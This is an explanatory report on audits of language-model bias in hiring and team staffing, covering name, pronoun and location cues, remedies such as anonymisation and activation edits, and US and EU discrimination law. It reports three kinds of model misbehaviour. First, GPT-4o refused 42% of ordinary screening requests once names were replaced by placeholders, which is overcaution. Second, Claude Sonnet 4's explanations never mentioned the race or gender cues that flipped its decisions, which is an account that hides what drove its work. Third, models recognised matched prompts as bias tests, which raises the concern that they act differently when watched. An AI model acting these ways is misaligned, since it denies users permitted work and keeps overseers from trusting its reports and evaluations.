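OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-sounding names, GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) showed no significant gap on race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the bias in the training text and later became more precise. That is plausible, but the early end of the trend rests on a single model, and models differ in more than age. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the largest race gap of all, 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names, while Llama 3.3 70B, which is about nine times larger and was released four months later, had almost none. The difference in size could matter more than four months of progress.

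Gao and colleagues did not test nonbinary pronouns or nationality, so we don't know whether those gaps have shrunk in the same way. The software-team audit used older models, so its they/them result may not hold for newer ones.

Other studies disagree about race. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested favoured women's names and stereotypically White names. Most of the later models in Gao's audit also favoured women's names. The difference on race may be because the 2026 paper's tasks were contrived choices between names.

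Two audits from the second half of 2026 fit the trend towards small average gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran also asked their models for yes-or-no shortlisting decisions. The models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the gap between Black- and White-sounding names was 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval that included zero. *Can AI Judge You?* tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found no significant difference between other Indian surnames and those associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes. Neither audit tested the strongest models of late 2026.

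Even the effect of list order varies between models. The models Rozado tested mostly favoured the first of two CVs, but all four models in *Can AI Judge You?* favoured the second. Two of those four picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it came first.

A small gap in a new model could also mean that the model recognised the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models lists of four applications that were identical except for the names, then asked in a separate session what the request was for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They did so just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so they were probably reacting to the near-identical text. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% of the answers mentioned fairness and the models still showed no significant gap, so recognition can't explain that result.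 But an auditor who puts both halves of a matched pair in one prompt is likely to learn only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

### Company details and job advertisements

Gao and colleagues' prompt gave only the employer's name, the job title, the place and the date, followed by one candidate. Employers' own prompts probably contain more, and Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that additions can create a gap. They put different names on real résumés of IT workers and included one of four instructions against discrimination in every prompt. With a short prompt, four open models showed race gaps of about 2 percentage points or less. When the researchers added Meta's name, a location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points,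 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

The gap stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the praise for diversity, a seemingly obvious cause, from the text of Meta's careers page. Company details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction. Gaps between men and women followed a similar pattern, always in favour of women, but were usually smaller.

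Asking the models to reason before answering removed the race gap, but the gap returned when the prompt said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. The researchers used an older Claude model for this test because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone. The gap's return matters for staffing because a team with few places also forces the model to be selective.

The wording of the job advertisement can also change the gap between women and men. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. When the advertisement used assertive words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85, a gap of 0.13 points in favour of men. With cooperative words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11,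 a gap of 0.42 points in favour of women.

The job titles also differed (for example, Senior Sales Strategist versus Patient Care Coordinator), but the pattern was similar when the researchers hid the titles. They compared the two wordings separately for women and for men, and found a significant change only for women. This is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether the gap itself changed.

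For race, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote two versions of each advertisement under the same job title. One used equal-opportunity language, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style".

| Candidate's stated race | Equal-opportunity wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
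| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

Under the second wording, which mentioned "cultural fit", scores fell further for candidates who were not White, and the paper describes this as a penalty. But those candidates had started higher, and White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings, so the change nearly closed a gap of 1.29 points between Black and White candidates. It could be called a penalty or the removal of an advantage, depending on which wording one treats as normal. The profiles also stated race and gender outright, which few real profiles do, and models tend to react more strongly to labels than to names.

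Some gaps persist after a large change of setting. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested five models in Japanese, with 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format and 12 pairs of Japanese names. The models scored women 0.16 points higher on average on a ten-point scale, although women hold only about 11% of management jobs in Japan and a model that copied local patterns might have favoured men. The paper reports the preference in all five models, but in Llama 3.3 it was not significant without an added instruction. Claude had also converted the résumés from American originals and kept the American careers, so the setting was less Japanese than the format and names suggest.

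### Removing names, pronouns and locations

Deleting the signal is the simplest remedy, because it makes the two versions of a profile identical. Hoffstedde and colleagues used the program OpenAI Privacy Filter to replace every name with a placeholder, and the gap in favour of women fell from 0.139 points to about 0.004. This confirms that names carried the gender signal and that the filter found them, but the models' preferences had not changed.

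The same logic applies to a pronoun tag or a location line, though Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only names. Locations are harder to leave out, because an employer may need to know a developer's working hours or right to work. The employer could replace "Lagos, Nigeria" with the relevant facts, such as "available from 9 to 5 London time", and check work permits after choosing the team.

Deleting names can also cause refusals. GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which the placeholder replaced the name. A staffing prompt needs some label to tell people apart, and a plain one such as "Candidate 4", similar to those Rozado used, might avoid this problem.

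The rest of the profile is a bigger problem. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each, keeping the job qualifications the same but adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. For example, a Malay woman's résumé might list Malay and volunteering at a mosque, while a Chinese man's might list Mandarin and a robotics club.

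The 18 models could infer ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues removed cues step by step for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, to see which cues mattered. Languages alone revealed ethnicity, while activities, volunteering and hobbies together revealed gender.

*Beyond the Name* (2026), a similar study of Australian résumés, warns that a model may be able to guess a candidate's group without the guess affecting its decisions. Tan and colleagues therefore measured decisions too. In one test, each model compared a résumé containing the cues with the neutral original. In the other, it scored every version from 1 to 100, and those with the top score for a job made the shortlist. Résumés with cues typical of Chinese and White candidates did best in both tests, and those with Indian and Malay cues did worst.

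The models mostly agreed on this order, but in the direct comparisons the best and worst groups' win rates were only about 6.5 percentage points apart on average. Adding any personal details at all had a larger effect, moving a typical model's overall win rate about 10 points from an even split.

Tan and colleagues chose deliberately stereotyped cues, so the effect of a real person's hobbies may be smaller. Some cues could also be relevant to the job. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and Mandarin may help in a Singapore business even when the advertisement does not ask for it. To check whether technical interest explained the results, the researchers compared occupations dominated by men, by women and by neither, and the order of the groups stayed similar. When they varied only the languages, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested, but this could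 still reflect the usefulness of Mandarin.

Hidden cues can also favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni technology group to anonymised résumés. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Deleting names, pronouns and locations should therefore reduce the gap, but an employer can't assume that the remaining gap is zero or predict whom it favours.

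### Instructions and internal edits

Telling a model to be fair worked in the short prompts that Karvonen and Marks tried first, but failed once they added company details. It had also failed in the experiment by Gerszberg and colleagues. When Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models in Japanese to ignore the candidate's name and gender completely, the gap fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points. Asking for reasons is no more dependable. Across the 18 models in the Singapore study, it slightly increased the average gap, though the gap shrank in some models and grew in others.

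Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing what happens inside the model. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it through many layers of calculation. The researchers fed a model texts about Black and White people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction *u* that tracks race. They then adjusted every list of activations *v*:

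*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*) *u*

*v* · *u* measures how far *v* lies along the race direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If texts about Black people average 4 along that direction and texts about White people average 2, the edit sets every text to 3. The remaining calculations then get no information about race from that direction, while everything at right angles to it stays the same. The researchers did the same for gender.

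The edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to under 1. It also reduced the preference for graduates of historically Black colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction using a different set of texts that were not designed to include college cues. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test, and their acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points in settings that had shown no bias.

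This edit has the best evidence of any remedy here, but few employers can use it yet because it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to models such as GPT and Claude do not provide. Karvonen and Marks also tested only Black and White candidates and only men and women. Someone would have to find and test separate directions for "they/them" and for each country, and a single direction may not be enough to capture nationality.

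### Human review

Leaving the final decision to a person, as many employers would prefer, helps only if that person sometimes overrules the model for the right reasons. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that favoured some races. Even when the AI's bias was moderate, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

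A reviewer can rarely detect bias from a single case. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when they changed the candidate's race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Each explanation would have looked sensible to a recruiter, and only comparing the two versions revealed the bias. Reviewers who see only the shortlist also miss the candidates the model wrongly rejected.

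### Erratic verdicts without a gap

A model can treat individuals unfairly without favouring any group. If changing the pronouns on 100 profiles gets five people onto the team and drops five others, the gap is zero, even though ten people's results depended on their pronouns.

A model can change its verdict between two versions of many profiles and still have a small average gap. Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 3,643 of its 24,024 race pairs, or 15%. About 2,180 of these changes favoured the Black-sounding name and 1,460 the White-sounding one, so most cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 points. Every model from 2024 or later changed its verdict in at least 547 pairs. This includes GPT-5.4-mini, which had no significant gap but changed its verdict in at least 2.3% of pairs.

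Score differences between individual names can be large. In *Can AI Judge You?*, GPT-OSS-120B scored the same résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname belongs to the disadvantaged group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Another model scored the name from that group higher, giving Sneha Yadav 78 and Sneha Jha 55. The researchers picked these cases after seeing the results, so they show extreme rather than typical differences.

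*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied this instability in nearly a million résumé summaries. Four older or smaller models summarised each résumé under eight names, one for each sex in each of four racial or ethnic groups. The first three sentences of a summary gave facts, and the fourth explained how well the candidate suited the job. Two judge models then scored the candidate's fit from 1 to 10 after reading the original résumé, the fourth sentence alone, or the whole summary.

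The researchers measured instability by counting how often two names for the same candidate fell on opposite sides of a cut-off. If *k* of the eight names pass, *k*(8 − *k*) of the 28 possible pairs are split in this way. With two passes and six failures, for example, 12 of the 28 pairs are split, or 43%. The table gives the average shares for a cut-off of 6, using summaries written by Gemma.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
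|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, their scores differed significantly between groups. Those differences disappeared when GPT-4o-mini read only the fourth sentence, but its decisions became less stable. An auditor who looked only at group averages would have called this an improvement. The whole summaries were less of a problem, since Gemma's decisions were somewhat less stable with them than with the résumés, but GPT-4o-mini's were slightly more stable.

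Names were not the main cause of the instability. In 72 to 88% of the cases where the tone of the fourth sentence shifted sharply with the name, it also shifted sharply when the researchers ran the same name again. Hoffstedde and colleagues saw similar instability after removing names, with 17% of identical prompt pairs receiving different scores even at temperature zero.

This suggests that an employer could add a cheap safeguard by running each application twice, unchanged, and sending any with conflicting results to a person. Nghiem and colleagues estimate that this would catch about three quarters of the cases that are sensitive to names. The employer would not need to know anyone's race or gender.

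### The same people rejected everywhere

A candidate unfairly rejected by one employer can usually apply to another, and Kline and colleagues found that human employers differ in whom they favour. If many employers rely on models that produce similar decisions, a candidate rejected by one employer may be rejected by all of them.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) measured this with ten open models from different developers. Each model chose which of two candidates to interview in 760 invented contests covering 76 occupations. One candidate in each contest came in eight versions that varied race, sex and age, and each model judged every version 20 times. The researchers counted a candidate as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

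When the same models were tested before and after post-training, the share of excluded candidates rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. If ten models chose between two candidates at random, at least nine would reject a given candidate about 1% of the time. If all ten always agreed, they would exclude about half the candidates, because one of the two loses each contest.

Most of the increase came from agreement about qualifications. After post-training, how well a candidate's skills, degree and past job titles matched the vacancy explained 16.5% of the variation in the models' choices, up from 9.3%. Race, sex and age together explained only about 1.6%. Much of the shared rejection therefore comes from better judgement, which benefits employers but means that people who are consistently second best are repeatedly rejected.

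The exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, sex and age. Age made the most difference, with older candidates excluded 20.1% of the time on average and younger ones 14.5%. Post-training made eight of the ten models less favourable to older candidates, whereas the average changes for race and sex came largely from a few unusual models.

The word "excluded" overstates the result. A candidate whom every model chose 45% of the time would count as excluded, but would have a 99.7% chance of at least one interview after ten independent applications. All ten models also compared the candidate with the same rival, while real applicants face different rivals for each job. The 17.3% is better read as a measure of agreement among the models than as the share of people who would never get an interview.

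The they/them gap in the software-team audit appeared in models from three different companies. If the pronouns caused this gap, a developer turned down by a company using one of those models would probably also do badly at companies using the other two. No single employer could see that pattern in its own data. For this reason, Bone and colleagues, who did not test pronouns or nationality, want regulators to run standard audits across firms and measure how closely the firms' biases match.

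## When a gap is unlawful discrimination

Discrimination law in the United States and the European Union covers two wrongs. Unequal treatment (disparate treatment in the US, direct discrimination in the EU) means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex. Unequal outcomes (disparate impact in the US, indirect discrimination in the EU) arise when a rule that mentions no such trait still disadvantages one group and the employer cannot justify it. The law firm Parsons Behle, in *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026), gives the example of a job that requires lifting 100 pounds. More women than men will fail, so the requirement is lawful only if the business needs it.

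Suppose an American company asks a model to choose from 400 developers who all live in the United States, half of them born there and half in Nigeria. In the prompt, the company tells the model to prefer people who have worked for a large American company.

| Selected | Born in the United States | Born in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Worked for a large American company | 112 of 160 (70%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
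| Did not | 8 of 40 (20%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Total | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |

The impact ratio is 0.67, but people with the same experience have the same chance of being selected. So an auditor who changed only the birthplace on each profile would find no gap. The Nigerian-born developers may have a claim based on unequal outcomes, but not one based on unequal treatment.

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, the developers would first have to show that a particular practice, here the preference for large companies, caused the difference. The company would then have to show that the preference was related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the company did so, the developers could still win by showing that it had refused an equally effective alternative that would have produced a smaller difference,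 such as a coding test.

Now suppose the company deletes the preference and the model selects half of each group, but changing a candidate's birthplace from the United States to Nigeria lowers their chance of selection by ten points. The impact ratio is 1 only because the Nigerian-born developers have stronger profiles. A matched pair would reveal this unequal treatment, but selection rates from the live system would not.

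Matched pairs do not settle a claim of unequal treatment, because American courts generally also require proof of a discriminatory motive. When a model makes the choice, it is unclear whose motive counts. Matched pairs can also help with a claim of unequal outcomes, where the applicants must prove what caused the gap.

### National origin, citizenship and residence

Title VII prohibits discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It applies to the terms and conditions of a job as well as hiring, so it can cover role assignment. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), a police department transferred a sergeant to a different job at the same rank and pay. The Supreme Court ruled that she had to show some harm from the transfer, but not significant harm. A developer whose employer assigned her documentation instead of coding because of her sex could bring a similar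 claim if she could show that documentation was the worse job.

National origin means the country where a person was born or their ancestors came from. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the term does not include citizenship, although an employer may not use a citizenship rule to discriminate by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing. It protects American citizens, refugees and many permanent residents, among others, but not people on temporary work visas. It does not cover which tasks an employee gets.

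The audits that used GitHub locations tested residence, which is not a protected characteristic under Title VII. The law also does not protect noncitizens who work outside the United States. If an American company's model rejected a Nigerian developer who would have worked from Lagos, the developer would have no Title VII claim, even if a matched pair proved that "Lagos, Nigeria" caused the rejection. A Nigerian-born developer in Houston who was rejected for being Nigerian would have a claim under Title VII.

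### Nonbinary people and stated pronouns

Title VII does not mention nonbinary people or pronouns. The best argument that it protects nonbinary people comes from *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court ruled that firing someone for being gay or transgender is discrimination because of sex. The Court asked whether the employer would have decided differently if the employee's sex had been different, which is close to the logic of a matched pair.

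The match is imperfect, because a pair that changes "she/her" to "they/them" changes the stated pronouns but not the person's sex. An employer could argue that it turns away everyone who lists "they/them", male or female, but the Court rejected the same defence from employers who turn away both gay men and lesbians. It also reasoned that an employer can discriminate by sex without knowing an applicant's sex, which matters when a profile has a neutral username. It is therefore reasonable to infer that the ruling extends to nonbinary applicants, but the Court did not decide the point.

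Federal agencies are currently unlikely to pursue Title VII claims on behalf of nonbinary applicants. An executive order of January 2025 directs agencies to recognise only two sexes. In January 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) rescinded guidance that had treated repeated, deliberate use of the wrong pronouns as possible harassment. Neither step changed Title VII or overruled *Bostock*, so applicants can still sue. State law can be clearer. For example, California's employment regulations define gender identity to include being neither male nor female.

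### Federal policy on unequal outcomes

The Supreme Court first recognised claims based on unequal outcomes in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. The current administration wants to narrow them. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) describes an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to give such claims low priority. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results alone and push employers towards decisions based on race.

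On their reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. The applicant has to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists. In the example above, a preference for experience at large companies would probably survive a legal challenge. The Office of Legal Counsel still accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

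The opinion binds only the EEOC, which requested it, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green in *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Private claims and claims under state law remain available, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

The four-fifths rule comes from the same guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Those agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. Kitahara and Yamaguchi overstate the rule when they describe a ratio below 0.8 as enough to make the employer justify its requirements. The rule guides enforcement agencies but does not bind courts, which can still rule against an employer whose ratio is 0.85.

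The rule may not survive in its present form. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines to the White House for review. The Office of Legal Counsel's specific objections were to other parts of the framework, chiefly the detailed studies employers must carry out to show that a selection test predicts job performance. Data may also become scarcer. ABC News's *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) describes a plan to stop requiring tens of thousands of private employers to report their workforce demographics.

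An employer who finds a low impact ratio cannot simply adjust the model's results by group. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better on it, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself unlawful treatment by race. Removing an unnecessary requirement carries less legal risk than adding points for a group. Many newer models show gaps in favour of women or minorities, and these are no safer for an employer than gaps in the other direction, because *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) confirmed that members of majority groups face no extra burden of proof.

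### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems but does not define discrimination. High-risk systems include those for recruiting and selecting people and those intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". A model that divides up a project among developers based on their biographies fits the quoted wording well, whether or not its choices are biased.

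The duties include documented risk management, checks on data, transparency and human oversight. The Act sets no impact ratio that a system must reach. It may also cover an employer who pastes a list of candidates into a general chatbot, even though the chatbot's maker did not intend it for staffing. Anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the maker's legal duties, so the employer may have more obligations than a customer of specialised hiring software.

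The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The duties bind employers from the original date unless the postponement took legal effect before then.

Discrimination claims rest on older EU directives, which prohibit both unequal treatment and unjustified unequal outcomes. The directive on racial and ethnic origin expressly excludes differences in treatment based on nationality. Free-movement law protects citizens of one member state from nationality discrimination in another, but a Nigerian or Indian applicant usually has to rely on ethnic origin or on national law. The directive on sex equality mentions gender reassignment in its preamble but does not mention nonbinary people or pronouns anywhere.

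### What mandatory audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though it could face a claim under other laws.

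The required categories follow the federal workforce report, which counts men and women and uses broad racial and ethnic groups, so the required ratios leave out nonbinary applicants. Even if an auditor added them, the city's rules would allow leaving them out if they made up less than 2% of the data. National origin is also missing. A Nigerian-born applicant would usually appear under "Black or African American", along with people whose families have lived in the United States for centuries. The audit covers role assignment only if it amounts to hiring or promotion, so an employer could give every coding job to men already on its staff without affecting the published figures.

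Anzenberg and colleagues calculated similar figures from about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. They counted a candidate as selected if the model's score for that candidate was at or above the model's median score. GPT-4o selected 68.4% of women and 68.2% of men, a ratio of 0.997. Its rates by race ranged from 59.3% for Native Americans to 76.6% for Asians, a ratio of 0.774. Combining sex and race can reveal larger gaps. GPT-4.1's lowest ratio was 0.873 by sex and 0.718 by race, but 0.603 for the combined groups.

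The researchers removed names, locations and other personal details before the models read the résumés. The racial gaps therefore cannot be reactions to names, but they could reflect real differences in experience, cues in the remaining text, or both. Local Law 144's ratios likewise show that groups fare differently under a tool, which is the starting point for a claim of unequal outcomes, but they cannot show why. The company behind the study also sells the hiring model that came out best in it.

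### Illinois and California

Newer state rules cover more traits and more decisions than Local Law 144, but do not require anyone to calculate an impact ratio. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination" in hiring, promotion and the terms of employment. Workers do not have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate. The state's list of protected traits includes national origin, citizenship status and gender-related identity, so it fits the audits of pronouns and country much better than federal law does. Employers also may not use postal codes as a stand-in for a protected group.

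California's rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, apply existing state discrimination law to these tools. Most importantly for auditors, a court hearing a discrimination case may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found, and what the employer did about it. A careful audit gives the employer a partial defence, but if the audit finds a penalty for "they/them" and the employer ignores it, the results become evidence against the employer.

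### The Workday case

The leading American lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns software that many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023, saying that he had been rejected for every one of the more than 100 jobs he had applied for through Workday's system. Judge Rita Lin let the claims of unequal outcomes proceed but rejected claims that Workday intended to discriminate, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs argue could have indicated his race. Karvonen and Marks found that language models do respond to that college's name, but by favouring its graduates.

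In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she ruled that Workday must also face claims under California law, including claims from applicants outside the state, because it allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The remaining claims concern race, sex, age and disability, and none tests the law on pronouns or national origin.

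In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to proceed as a class. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments: each employer switches on and configures the features itself, recruiters make the decisions, and for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that the software scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

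Only a comparison of rejection rates could show whether Workday's disputed features hurt applicants' chances. Workday argues that applicants describe the same result, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most applicants would report rejections from both groups even if the features made matters worse. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers made about 27 million offers on 356 million applications through Workday in 2024, or one for every 13 applications.

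The argument about settings is more serious, and Lin has answered it only provisionally. When she approved the collective, she reasoned that if statistics can prove a single policy's overall effect, "unit-level differences do not defeat the prima facie discrimination case", as Mealey's reported in *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

### Laboratory audits as evidence against an employer

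Live data often don't record the relevant trait or show what caused a gap. A laboratory audit using matched pairs can do both, even for groups too small for an impact ratio, such as people who list "they/them". If courts adopt the stricter view of causation in the June 2026 opinion, raw differences in selection rates will count for less, so experiments will become more valuable to applicants.

The main objection is that the audit may have tested a different system from the employer's. Gao and colleagues point out that bias varies with the model and the prompt. An employer can reply that its own prompt describes the job, that it uses a later version of the model, and that a recruiter reviews every list. A person who sues must also usually show that the model caused them to lose a place, while a matched pair may show only that the model tends to penalise Nigerian birthplaces.

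These objections are strong against published studies of general models. The software-team audit by Parziale and colleagues would give a nonbinary applicant a reason to ask which model an employer used, but it could not prove that the employer discriminated. The objections are much weaker if the auditor uses the employer's own records. A court could order the company to produce its stored prompts, the original lists of candidates and the model version, and an expert could rerun the prompts with only the pronouns or birthplace changed. This would measure how the system treated the real applicants. The only remaining question would be whether a recruiter would have overruled the model, and the company's hiring records could help answer it.

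Such a test is possible only if the employer kept the prompts and the vendor still offers the old model. An employer that staffs teams by pasting names into a chatbot may have neither. An applicant would then have to rely on a reconstruction, which is open to most of the same objections as a published audit.
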